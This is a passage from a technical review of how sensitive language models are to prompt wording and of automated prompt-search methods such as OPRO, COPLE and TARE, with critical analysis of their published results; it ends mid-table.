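One of the test questions was "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?" When the researchers changed the heading "Answers" to "ANSWERS", the model switched from the correct option, dogs, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" dropped from 0.52 to −0.06, so that combination no longer supported the right answer.

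This was typical. When a change of template altered the answer, about half of the strong interactions changed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and their approximate size. Most also changed substantially when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues regard this as instability that a comparison of answers would miss. It may be a sign that other edits could change the answer, but on its own it doesn't harm someone who only uses the answers.

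To compare models, they averaged the relative change in the strong interactions. For an interaction that goes from $a$ to $b$, this is

$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2},$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the sign reverses. Fifty open models scored between 1.27 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and 1.75 (Mistral-7B-v0.3). A drop from 0.52 to −0.06 counts as much as a drop from 0.52 to −0.52, so the measure exaggerates small reversals. Still, models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers.

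Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

| Factor | Steadier | Less steady |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Models trained further on instructions or dialogue | Base models without this training |
| Size | Larger models | Smaller models of the same series |
| Architecture | Dense models, which use all their parameters on every input | Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through some of their sub-networks |
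| Solved examples | Prompts with one to three examples | Prompts with none |

The researchers still found a difference between architectures when they compared models that use a similar number of parameters at a time. They suggest that a small edit can send the input through different sub-networks. For most models, adding the first solved example helped much more than adding a second or third.

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, larger models lost more on MMLU than smaller ones, partly because the smaller models' scores were already low and had less room to fall. The larger losses therefore need not conflict with the advantage of larger models.

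Qin and colleagues propose that all four factors work mainly by steadying interactions among a small share of the input words. Interactions involving up to a third of the words were the steadiest to begin with, and each factor steadied them further. Those involving more than two thirds were the least steady and barely improved. These results don't explain why fine-tuning or a solved example steadies small interactions so much more than large ones.

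The main experiments changed only capital letters, colons and the marks beside the options. The researchers then repeated the analysis on open-ended tasks with paraphrased and reordered instructions, and found the same four factors and the same pattern. They didn't test one-word swaps separately. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the egg question and its four options have 13 words, and there are 8,192 ways to hide or show them for every template.

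Someone who can't switch models can still add a solved example to make the prompt less sensitive to wording. Yang and colleagues' results support this, as does *PromptRobust*, where attacks did less damage to prompts with examples. But examples can also reduce this sensitivity by letting the model ignore the instruction.

### High scores and low variation

We can't use any of these explanations to identify good wordings in advance. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* approaches that problem statistically, by studying which instructions keep their quality when reworded.

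For each of 12,000 instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten new versions, two of each of these kinds:

- a thorough rewording with the same meaning
- the instruction surrounded by irrelevant text, such as historical trivia
- a very different style, such as that of a legal contract
- a vaguer version, with words like "roughly" and "if applicable"
- a messy version with typos and irregular spacing

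Another model, Qwen-plus, answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. The researchers then computed the mean and standard deviation of each instruction's 11 scores and fitted a line:

$$\text{mean} = 93.60 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}, \qquad R^2 = 0.70.$$

The line predicts a mean of 88 for an instruction with a standard deviation of 5, and 72 for one with a standard deviation of 20. With an $R^2$ of 0.70, the line accounts for 70% of the variation in the means. The paper calls this relationship a scaling law and suggests that the same features of wording make prompts both effective and steady.

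But scores with an upper limit tend to produce such a line by themselves. If the mean of several scores between 1 and 100 is $\mu$, their standard deviation can't exceed

$$\sqrt{(\mu - 1)(100 - \mu)},$$

which is about 40 for a mean of 80 and about 10 for a mean of 99. This strict limit matters only near the top. A softer ceiling matters more, because the judge's instructions reserved scores of 95 and above for outstanding answers. A competent answer would therefore score somewhat below that and could fall much further than it could rise. A bad answer to one version then lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation at the same time.

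A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that every instruction scores 94 in its original form and in the four versions that only change the phrasing or style. The other six versions, with irrelevant text, vagueness or typos, each lose $d$ points, and $d$ differs from one instruction to the next. Then

$$\text{mean} = 94 - \tfrac{6}{11}d, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \tfrac{\sqrt{30}}{11}d,$$

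and therefore

$$\text{mean} = 94 - 1.10 \times \text{standard deviation}.$$

This is almost the same as the published line. The real data are certainly messier, and the calculation doesn't prove that they arose in this way. But it does show that such a line can appear without any special link between quality and steadiness, because in this invented case both numbers measure how much worse an instruction performs when someone spoils it.

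The judge saw all 11 answers at once, next to the original instruction, and was told to use the whole scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences. Some of the spread may therefore come from how the judge was told to score. An answer that suited a vaguer version of the instruction could also lose points because the judge compared it with the precise original. Since the model answered each prompt only once, the standard deviation also includes variation that would appear between identical runs.

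The regression is weak evidence about one-word changes because it combines reworded instructions with other kinds of changes. Typos and irrelevant text test whether a model can cope with messy input, and a vaguer instruction can mean something different. The paper doesn't give a separate regression for the versions that only reword the instruction.

### Specialist terms and explicit directives

To find what steady instructions have in common, the researchers picked the 3,247 with an above-median mean and a below-median standard deviation. They looked for words and short phrases that were more common in this group than in the other 8,753, and described two patterns.

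One pattern is specialist vocabulary, such as "algorithm", "protocol" and "specification". They say "Check the inputs" could refer to data types or to logical validity, while "Validate function parameters" is clearly about programming. The other pattern is explicit instructions on what to do and how to set out the answer, such as "compare and contrast" or "step-by-step explanation", instead of an open request like "Tell me about X".

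Both patterns are plausible, but this comparison can't show that they cause steadiness. The instructions ask for different things, so a word like "algorithm" may be common in the steady group because of the tasks it appears in. Specialist terms have few synonyms, so a rewriter may leave them unchanged, which would make the versions of a technical instruction more alike. There is also some doubt about which group the published phrases describe, because the chart's title refers to high sensitivity and its caption to high robustness.

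A better test is to rewrite the same instruction. The researchers used an automated agent that replaced general descriptions with specialist terms, then added directives about the steps and format of the answer. They compared the original and rewritten prompts on 2,000 samples in each of six domains.

| Domain | Mean judge score, before → after | Standard deviation of judge scores, before → after | Change in standard deviation of text overlap |
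|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 | −40.7% |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 | −46.9% |
| Mathematics | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 | −37.3% |
| Format conversion | 80.8 → 84.7 | 11.8 → 8.4 | −49.7% |
| Health and medicine | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 | −50.1% |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 | −38.4% |

The paper's abstract reports a 40.7% cut in variation for code. That figure comes from the last column and refers to ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. ROUGE-L doesn't measure whether a program works, and its variation can fall just because the answers are laid out more alike. The judge's scores are more relevant, and for code their standard deviation fell by almost the same amount, 40.4%.

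Rewriting the prompts reduced variation in all six domains, but the published examples suggest that it often changed the request. The paper illustrates its method with "Write a python function to sort a list", which led to answers ranging from built-in functions to slow sorting methods. The improved prompt specifies QuickSort, and the answers converge because it rules out other methods. The original prompt left the method open, so a model that varied its method was not over-sensitive.

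Other rewrites did part of the task for the model. One mathematics problem asked for code that finds the highest of several mountain peaks without built-in sorting or maximum functions. The rewritten prompt included instructions to create a variable for the maximum elevation, set it to −1 and loop through the list, which is most of the solution. For a format conversion task, the paper describes a rewrite that turned an abstract or impossible request into a concrete engineering simulation. Some of the higher scores may therefore reflect easier tasks.

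In creative writing and health, mean scores fell as the answers became more uniform. The researchers argue that rewriting the prompts gives up some high scores to raise the lowest ones. In creative writing, the score two standard deviations below the mean rose from about 61 to 64, but the score one standard deviation below fell from about 70 to 68. Someone who wants one good story would probably prefer the original prompts, which had a higher average and more chance of an exceptional result.

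A fairer experiment would hold the request constant by comparing "Use QuickSort to sort the list" with a plain description of the same method, and rewording both prompts in the same ways. It would also add specialist terms and directives separately, because the agent always added them together, along with a lot of extra text. Until someone runs such a test, the safest way to apply the advice is to state only the requirements the writer has. A programmer who needs QuickSort should name it, but one who would accept any correct sort gains little from the extra constraint.

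## Searching word by word for a higher score

General advice about wording only gives people ideas to try. Someone with a set of solved examples can have a program test many wordings and keep the one that scores best. This works with black-box access because the program needs only the model's answers. Search methods differ mainly in how they produce new wordings.

### Whole instructions from a language model

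In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the new instructions. At each step of their method, OPRO, the model receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, a few solved examples, and a request for a new instruction that scores as high as possible. The program sends this prompt eight times, scores the resulting instructions and updates the list.

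"Large Language Models as Optimizers" applied OPRO to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the model solving them. The best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2% on the test problems, compared with 71.8% for the well-known "Let's think step by step".

The search scored each instruction on 3.5% of the training problems, or about 260. A full run of 200 steps therefore takes up to 420,000 calls to the model. Much shorter runs can do nearly as well. "Let's do the math!" appeared at the sixth step, after at most 13,000 calls, and scored 78.2% on the training problems.

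Yang and colleagues also found that similar instructions could have very different scores:

| Instruction | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8% |
| Let's solve the problem together. | 60.5% |
| Let's work together to solve this problem step by step. | 49.4% |

The third instruction combines the first two but does worse than either. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the 22-point gap between the first and third is far too large to be sampling error. But those two instructions differ by several words, so the gap doesn't show the effect of changing just one. The same paper contains one pair that differs only by the word "together". "Let's solve the problem" scored 60.8%, almost the same as the version with "together".

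This version of PaLM 2-L also had no training in following instructions. It received each sentence as the opening of its own answer and continued from there. Two openings can mean nearly the same thing and still lead naturally to different kinds of text, so the result may not apply to a model that treats the sentence as a request.

### How COPLE changes one word at a time

COPLE, the method of Zhan and colleagues, starts from a human-written instruction and changes it word by word. It edits only the task description and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the sentence that lists the allowed answers.

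The program first draws a proxy set of 100 solved examples. For most tasks these came from the training data, and Zhan and colleagues measured final accuracy on separate validation items. Let $L(D)$ be the loss of a task description $D$ on the proxy set, here the share of examples the model gets wrong.

Next, the program deletes each word in turn and measures how much the loss changes. The influence of word $d_i$ is

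$$I(d_i) = \left| L(D) - L(D_{\setminus i}) \right|,$$

where $D_{\setminus i}$ is the description without that word. The formula resembles the one in TextFooler, except that it ignores the sign, so a word also counts as influential if the model does better without it.

The table shows this applied to the instruction for QQP, the Quora dataset of possible duplicate questions. The scores are invented, and the model gets 35 of the 100 examples right with the full instruction.

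| Deleted word | Correct answers without it | Influence (points) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 36 | 1 | not searched |
| identify | 30 | 5 | 4 |
| whether | 45 | 10 | 1 |
| the | 34 | 1 | not searched |
| sentences | 28 | 7 | 3 |
| have | 33 | 2 | 6 |
| the | 35 | 0 | not searched |
| same | 31 | 4 | 5 |
| meaning | 26 | 9 | 2 |

COPLE searches only the most influential 70% of the words, which is six of these nine. It begins with "whether". RoBERTa proposes its 30 most likely fillers for that position, and the program adds a 31st candidate, which is to leave the word out. It tests all 31 on the proxy set and picks the best,

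$$c^* = \arg\min_{c \,\in\, C_i} L(D_{i \to c}),$$

where $C_i$ is the list of candidates and $D_{i \to c}$ is the current description with candidate $c$ in position $i$. If the best candidate lowers the loss, it replaces the original word. Otherwise the word stays. The program then moves on to "meaning", and RoBERTa bases its new fillers on the description as it now stands. After the sixth word the search ends.

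This is a greedy search, meaning it takes the best available change at each step and never goes back. Each of the six words can stay, disappear or become one of 30 others, so there are $32^6$ possible descriptions, or about a billion. COPLE tests 186 candidates. It will miss a pair of changes that help together if the first doesn't help on its own. It also computes the words' influences only once, so the order can be out of date after the first few replacements.

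### Counting the model calls

Testing one description takes one call to the model for each example in the proxy set. With $n$ words, $m$ of them searched, $k$ fillers for each and $r$ examples, the total is

$$r \left[ (1 + n) + m(k + 1) \right].$$

The first part covers the original description and the $n$ deletions, and the second covers the candidates. The nine-word QQP instruction therefore requires 100 × (10 + 186) = 19,600 calls. Using 5 fillers and 20 examples reduces this to 20 × (10 + 36) = 920 calls.

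Almost all the calls in the full setting go to testing fillers, so testing fewer of them is the biggest saving after shrinking the proxy set. Ranking the words takes only 1,000 calls. RoBERTa adds very little compute because it is small and runs only once per searched word.

A commercial service may charge for every call, and each call includes the whole prompt, so long items make the search more expensive even when the instruction is short.

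### Average gains on three models

Zhan and colleagues tested COPLE on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes CoLA and QQP, and on four parts of the MMLU exam. They ran each search three times with different random seeds. They used only four of the GLUE tasks for GPT-3.5.

| Model | Original instructions | After COPLE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 44.15% | 56.04% | 11.89 points |
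| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 60.60% | 64.73% | 4.13 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.92% | 65.59% | 6.67 points |

The model with the lowest starting score gained the most. All three models are now old, and there appears to be no published test of COPLE on a model released in 2026.

The averages combine very different results from individual tests. Llama-2's accuracy on QQP rose from 27.58% to 57.11%, but on the science part of MMLU it rose only from 28.04% to 31.46%. The MMLU gain was about eleven questions, which sampling error alone could easily produce.

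### The effect of each setting

To see which parts of the method matter, Zhan and colleagues reduced one setting at a time and ran Llama-2 on CoLA and on "Other", MMLU's group of miscellaneous subjects. The last column shows how many calls each setting would take for a nine-word instruction.

| Setting | CoLA | MMLU-Other | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, no search | 33.27% | 38.59% | none |
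| Only the most influential word | 46.50% | 44.04% | 4,100 |
| 5 fillers for each word instead of 30 | 57.65% | 44.79% | 4,600 |
| 20 proxy examples instead of 100 | 62.96% | 41.13% | 3,920 |

On MMLU-Other, the full search reached 46.20%, so changing a single word achieved about 70% of the full gain with about a fifth of the calls. More changes tended to help, but a moderate number came close to the best result.

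The small proxy set did well on CoLA and badly on MMLU-Other, where it gained only 2.5 points. The size of the effects probably explains the difference. With 20 examples, each answer is worth five points, so the program can detect a wording that raises accuracy by 25 points but will often miss one that raises it by five. The smallest setting in the previous calculation, with 5 fillers and 20 examples, combines two reductions that the study tested only separately, so its results could be worse than those of either reduction alone.

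Ranking the words by influence helped a little. When the program went through them in random order, average accuracy on MMLU fell from 35.66% to 34.17%.

| Part of MMLU | By influence (standard deviation) | Random order (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| STEM | 31.46% (0.54) | 30.32% (0.88) |
| Humanities | 27.90% (1.77) | 25.48% (1.64) |
| Social sciences | 37.09% (0.79) | 36.20% (1.29) |
| Other | 46.20% (0.40) | 44.69% (1.14) |

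The ranked search did better in all four parts, but by only one to two and a half points, and each figure is an average of three runs. Most of the gain evidently comes from testing many candidates, and the order of testing matters less. This makes sense if many of the influences are small. In the invented example, a single answer puts "have" above "Please" in the ranking.

Zhan and colleagues also ran the search directly on the validation items, so it selected wordings using the same items that measured their accuracy. The ordinary search came close to this result, and they concluded that COPLE is near optimal. The comparison supports the narrower claim that 100 examples were a reasonable substitute for the full validation set. Both searches were greedy and used the same kind of replacement words, so neither shows how well the best of the billion possible descriptions would do.

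### The wordings that won

Many of the winning instructions no longer describe the task.

| Model and task | Original | After COPLE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, film reviews (SST-2) | …as positive or negative. | …as positive or constructive. |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU science | The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about… | The following are infinite choice questions (NO answers) within… |
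| Llama-2, CoLA | Does this sentence make sense? | Did THIS sentence make? |
| Llama-2, QQP | Please identify whether the sentences have the same meaning. | …since the posts have the same text. |
| Mistral, QNLI | Please identify whether the sentence answers the question. | …whether any sentence asked either question. |
| Llama-2, paraphrases (MRPC) | Do both sentences mean the same thing? | Do both sentences mean a same thing? |

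Only the last row keeps the original meaning, but its grammar is wrong. "Positive or constructive" leaves no label for a bad review. Asking whether posts "have the same text" is stricter than asking whether they have the same meaning, since two questions can be duplicates without sharing a word.

Zhan and colleagues also ran COPLE on prompts with extra material, and some of these results are stranger. In a Llama-2 prompt with one solved example, the instruction for film reviews ended with "positive or positive". Mistral's one-example prompt for QNLI became "Please repeat in the affirmative regarding the question". One of Llama-2's instructions for an entailment task became a question about whether the premise "opposes" the hypothesis, nearly the reverse of the original question.

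The models could still do the tasks because COPLE left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In Mistral's prompt, "positive or constructive" was still followed by an instruction to answer only with the labels "positive" or "negative", and then by a film review, which was enough to work out the task. A model that ignores a wrong instruction in this way shows over-stability, and we can learn little from its score about whether it responds to small differences in meaning.

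The paper nevertheless presents the new instructions as similar in meaning to the old ones, citing average sentence similarities of 0.77 and 0.79. Such scores can stay high even when a swap reverses the meaning.

Another measurement in the same paper agrees better with a reader's impression. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

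Zhan and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model. For Llama-2's instructions, perplexity rose from 267 to 756. A perplexity of 267 means that GPT-2 is, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 267 equally likely ones.

They suggest that words which are challenging for a language model may improve its performance. But the search would probably raise perplexity even if odd words had no benefit. The original instructions are fluent, most of the 31 candidates for each position are less so, and the score doesn't penalise bad English, so whichever candidate wins is likely to be odder than the word it replaces. To test the suggestion, someone could check whether, among all the candidates for a position, the less predictable ones score higher on average.

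COPLE's results are good evidence that editing a few words can raise a score, but weak evidence that the model is over-sensitive, because that would require the meaning to stay the same. A search that discarded candidates with a different meaning might gain much less, and the paper doesn't report one.

### Comparison with a constant answer

Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in the model's judgement, if one label is much more common than the others. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* gives the share of each label in the GLUE validation sets, which *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) calls development sets. A program that ignored the items and always gave the most common label would score as follows:

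| Task | Accuracy of a constant answer |
|---|---|
| CoLA | 69.1% |
| MRPC | 68.4% |
| QQP | 63.2% |
| RTE (entailment) | 52.7% |
| SST-2 | 50.9% |
| QNLI | 50.5% |
| MNLI (matched half) | 35.5% |

On CoLA, always answering "Yes" gets 69.1%, while the highest score in the table of settings is 62.96%. On QQP, always answering "unequal" gets 63.2%, which is also more accurate than the model with COPLE's instruction, at 57.11%.

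The search may even have raised CoLA accuracy by making Llama-2 say "Yes" more often. Suppose that a model answers "Yes" to a share $y$ of the sentences and "No" to the rest, without any regard to whether they are acceptable. Its expected accuracy is

$$0.691\,y + 0.309\,(1 - y) = 0.309 + 0.382\,y.$$

A model that cannot tell good sentences from bad ones could score 33.27%, Llama-2's accuracy under the original instruction, by answering "Yes" to 6% of the sentences. It could score 62.96%, Llama-2's accuracy under the new wording, by answering "Yes" to 84%. The whole gain of almost 30 points could therefore come from answering "Yes" more often. A model with some real ability could also get the same scores, so the paper would have to report how often Llama-2 gave each answer to help distinguish the two explanations.

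The search's scoring rewards such wordings. In CoLA's training data, 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable, so a random proxy set will usually contain about 70 acceptable sentences in every hundred. A candidate that pushes the model towards "Yes" therefore gains points on the proxy set, whatever else it does.

Constant answers can't explain all of COPLE's gains. If all eleven tests count equally and a fixed letter gets about 25% on MMLU, giving the same answer to every question in a test would average about 45%. Llama-2 started at almost exactly that level and ended 11 points above it, so it must have done clearly better than a constant answer on some tests. Mistral and GPT-3.5 were already well above that level before the search.

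Zhan and colleagues reported accuracy for every task, but a different measure would have exposed the problem on CoLA. *GLUE* (2018), the paper that introduced the collection, scores CoLA by the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. *Tackling Multiple Tasks with One Single Learning Framework* (2022) notes that uninformed guessing scores 0. The score is positive only if a model answers "Yes" more often to acceptable sentences than to unacceptable ones.

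For MRPC and QQP, *GLUE* also reports the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of pairs the model calls equivalent that really are) and recall (the share of equivalent pairs it finds). A model can still score high on F1 by giving the same answer every time. Always answering "Yes" on MRPC finds every equivalent pair and is right 68.4% of the time, which gives an F1 of 81%.

Drawing the same number of examples for each label can remove most of this incentive. On a balanced proxy set with two labels, any constant answer scores 50%, and a wording that only shifts the model towards one label gains nothing.

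### Recovered format and better answers

Zhan and colleagues used exact-match scoring, so a new instruction could raise the score by making the model reply with only the label, even if the model got no better at the task. They say that COPLE recovers the model's ability both to follow instructions and to solve the task, but the accuracies don't show how much each contributed.

If $F$ is the share of replies in the accepted format and $C$ is the accuracy among those replies, the exact-match score is

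$$E = F \times C.$$

On QQP, $E$ rose from 27.58% to 57.11%. The paper reports only $E$, so the gain could have come from $F$, $C$ or both. If 61% of Llama-2's formatted answers were correct under both wordings, an increase in $F$ from 45% to 94% would account for the entire gain. If every reply was already a valid label, $C$ must have roughly doubled.

The first explanation is more likely for much of the gain on QQP. Always answering "equal" scores 36.8% and always answering "unequal" scores 63.2%, so any mixture of guesses should score between the two. Llama-2 scored 27.58%, which is lower than guessing can readily explain. Either it systematically gave the wrong label or many of its replies were not labels. With three solved examples in the prompt, it scored even lower, at 23.03%, and COPLE raised this to 57.61%.

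Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, measured correctness and format separately. They asked models to solve GSM8K problems and reply in JSON, a structured data format that programs can read. They counted an answer as usable only if it was both correct and valid JSON. Their search method, AloLab, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to study the model's replies and rewrite the whole instruction.

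| Model | Correct, hand-written prompt | Usable, hand-written prompt | Usable, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-9B | 88.4% | 0% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% | 0% | 95.2% |

Both models solved the problems just as well before the search as after it. The search greatly increased the number of usable answers because the models had previously wrapped every reply in the marks that set off computer code in a chat window, and the strict parser (the program that reads the JSON) rejected all of them. A few lines of code to remove the marks would have had nearly the same effect. Galeone and colleagues show this themselves, since they found the 88.4% and 95.7% by using a more lenient parser.

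AloLab made about 1,000 calls to the target model for each search on GSM8K, fewer than COPLE. But its results depended heavily on the model doing the rewriting. When the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku replaced Sonnet 4.5, the average share of usable answers for Llama 3.1-8B fell from 84% to 61%, and the standard deviation between runs rose from under 1 point to almost 22. COPLE avoids this dependence because its candidates come from RoBERTa and a fixed procedure.

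A search can also improve the answers while making the format worse. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested three current methods that rewrite whole instructions, GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, on Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the tests was HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. The original prompt asked for a single JSON object "and nothing else". The search scored only whether the answer inside the object matched the expected text and ignored anything around the object.

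Each reply could contain at most 200 tokens, the pieces of text that models generate. Han and Kim later repeated the test with the same prompts and a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| HotpotQA | Original | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| No readable answer, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Correct answers, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
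| Reasoning before the object, 1,024 tokens | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

The new prompts often led the model to write its reasoning before the JSON object, although almost all of them still contained the instruction to output nothing else. Under the short length limit, many replies ended before the answer appeared. With a longer limit, every reply contained a readable answer and accuracy rose further. MIPROv2 went from the worst of the three methods to the best, so the ranking of search methods depended on the length limit, a setting unrelated to the wording.

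Part of the gain in correct answers is probably real, because reasoning helps with questions that take several steps, but Han and Kim didn't test the effect of reasoning separately. Some of the gain may come from shorter answers. The original prompt allowed up to 20 words, and a correct answer in a full phrase counts as wrong if the expected text is just a name.

They also tried giving a score of zero to any reply that broke a stated requirement, similar to exact-match scoring in COPLE. With GEPA, the share of replies in strictly valid JSON rose from 19% to 74%, while correct answers fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. With TextGrad, valid replies rose from 64% to 78% and correct answers fell from 51.7% to 37.7%. MIPROv2 returned the original prompt unchanged in every run. That prompt broke the format rule on more than 90% of items, so almost everything scored zero at the start.

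Reading a few dozen replies to the original prompt before starting a search is therefore worthwhile. If most of the failures are correct answers in the wrong format, fixing the format takes far fewer calls than the 19,600 used in a search. A later search can then compare wordings by how well the model does the task.

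## Searching for a prompt whose rewordings also score well

COPLE looks for the prompt with the highest score, so it would choose prompt A in the invented example below. Each prompt has three rewordings that mean the same thing.

| | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | **88%** | 71% | 69% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Prompt B | 84% | 83% | 82% | 67% | **79%** | 67% |
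| Prompt C | 78% | 77% | 76% | 75% | 76.5% | **75%** |

Prompt B has the highest average accuracy and prompt C the highest worst-case accuracy. The average is the accuracy to expect if people use all four wordings equally often. The worst case matters more if each branch of a company writes its own version of the instruction and keeps it, because with prompt A one branch could keep getting only 60% accuracy.

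### The worst-case objective

Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, express the preference for prompt C as a formula:

$$\min_{p} \; \max_{p' \in B(p,\, \rho)} L(p').$$

Here $L(p')$ is the loss of a prompt $p'$, such as its share of wrong answers. $B(p, \rho)$ is the set of prompts whose meaning lies within a distance $\rho$ of prompt $p$, including $p$ itself. The maximum is the highest loss in that set, and the minimum selects the $p$ for which this highest loss is lowest. For the three prompts in the table, the maximum is 40%, 33% and 25%, so the formula selects C.

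Wan and colleagues adapted the idea from sharpness-aware minimisation, a method of training neural networks that looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly. They call a prompt "sharp" if small rewordings raise its loss steeply.

Nobody can list every rewording of a prompt, so a search has to sample a few, which makes its worst-case figure optimistic.

The distance $\rho$ is also less exact than it looks. In the conference version of the paper, a strong language model judges whether two prompts are close in meaning. Wan and colleagues instruct this model to make minor changes that keep the intent, but they do not specify a value of $\rho$, so in practice the set $B$ consists of whatever prompts the model writes.

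### One round of TARE

TARE, the search method in the paper, needs only black-box access to the model that will use the prompt. A second, stronger model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet) writes the rewordings and revisions. Suppose the current prompt tells the model that it is a helpful counting assistant, asks it to count some objects step by step, and asks for only the final number. One round then has five steps:

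1. The stronger model writes three rewordings. One of them changes "helpful" to "supportive" and "count" to "tally".
2. The target model answers three training questions under each rewording, and the program picks the rewording with the most errors.
3. The stronger model receives the current prompt, the worst rewording, the results of both, and written criticism of the answers. It writes a revised prompt that should fix the failure and withstand similar changes.
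4. The stronger model writes three new rewordings of the current prompt and three of the revised one. The program tests all six on the same three questions and keeps the prompt whose worst rewording makes fewer errors.
5. The program runs the worst rewording of the new prompt on a separate validation set. It accepts the round only if this rewording does better than the worst rewording from the round before.

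If $q_{\text{old}}$ and $q_{\text{new}}$ are those two rewordings, the condition in the last step is

$$L_{\text{valid}}(q_{\text{new}}) \le L_{\text{valid}}(q_{\text{old}}) - \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest improvement that counts. If the new rewording fails, the program samples more rewordings or asks for smaller changes.

The validation step is essential because each answer in a batch of three counts for 33 points. But it tests only the rewording of the new prompt that scored worst on three questions. Another rewording could do much worse on the validation set, and the program wouldn't detect it.

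The rewordings may also differ in meaning. The stronger model must preserve the intent but also look for versions that might perform worse, and it can easily produce one by dropping part of the task. In the paper's sample revision request, the original prompt contains "Think step by step" and the supposed rewording leaves it out. The two versions have identical marks on all three questions, so this batch gave no evidence that the rewording was worse.

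Wan and colleagues contrast a fragile prompt, "Count the items below", with a good revision, "List the items one by one and count them". The revision includes a method as well as a goal. Like rewriting for specificity, TARE may therefore make a prompt more robust by adding instructions instead of rewording the existing ones.

### How ATARE treats fragile parts

TARE rewords all parts of a prompt equally. Its variant ATARE tries to find out which parts are fragile and changes those less. The earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Magic Words* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2025), describes how ATARE could learn this from errors. For each part $j$ of the prompt, the program takes the largest increase in loss among the sampled rewordings that changed that part:

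$$s_j = \max_{p' \text{ changes } j} \big[ L(p') - L(p) \big]_+ .$$

The plus sign means that a decrease counts as zero. The program then updates a running weight $w_j$ and uses it to set the chance of editing each part in the next round:

$$w_j \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, w_j + \alpha\, s_j, \qquad \Pr(\text{edit } j) \propto \left( \frac{1}{w_j} \right)^{\beta}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives the latest round more influence, and a larger $\beta$ steers edits more strongly away from fragile parts. The paper rescales the weights to add up to 1, which doesn't affect the chances. In the invented example below, all three weights start at 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1.

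| Part of the counting prompt | Extra errors when changed | New weight | Chance of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the final number | 2 of 3 | 0.43 | 14% |
| Think step by step | 1 of 3 | 0.27 | 23% |
| You are a helpful assistant | 0 of 3 | 0.10 | 62% |

This works only if different rewordings change different parts. If every rewording changes all three, as in the paper's examples for TARE, the program assigns each part the same blame and cannot identify which one is fragile.

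The conference version replaces the measurement by having the stronger model sort the prompt into constraints (such as output formats), methods and style. ATARE then assumes that constraints are the most fragile and style the least. Both versions of the paper contain the same instructions for this sorting and the same table of results, so the published results for ATARE probably come from the sorting, not from learned weights.

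A search that changes fragile parts less tests the prompt least where it is most likely to fail. It therefore gives less protection to someone whose colleagues will freely rephrase the output rule. There is still good reason to keep changes to that rule small, because a large one could alter the task.

### The number of calls

With $K$ rewordings in the first step, $M$ revised prompts, $\tilde{K}$ rewordings of each prompt in the fourth step and $b$ questions per batch, one round takes

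$$\big[ K + (M+1)\tilde{K} \big]\, b$$

calls to the target model. The published settings are $K = 3$, $M = 1$, $\tilde{K} = 3$ and $b = 3$, so a round takes (3 + 2 × 3) × 3 = 27 calls. Twelve rounds take 324, compared with 19,600 for COPLE on a nine-word instruction.

This count leaves out validation, which probably takes more calls than the rest of the search. Most of the tasks have 100 validation questions, and testing one rewording on all of them in every round adds about 1,200 calls. GSM8K has 300 validation questions, which adds about 3,600. The stronger model also has to write the rewordings, criticism and revisions. The target model reasons step by step before each answer, so a call can take far more computation than one of COPLE's, where the model only returns a label.

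### Accuracy compared with TextGrad and Revolve

Wan and colleagues compared their methods with TextGrad, which revises a prompt in response to written criticism of the model's answers, and with Revolve, which also considers how the answers changed over earlier rounds. They used GSM8K and three reasoning tasks: counting objects, working out when a person was free, and tracking objects that people swap. Five target models and two stronger models gave 40 comparisons. In the table, some gains are large, some are small and some are zero.

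| Task and target model (stronger model) | "Think step by step" | TextGrad | Revolve | TARE | ATARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
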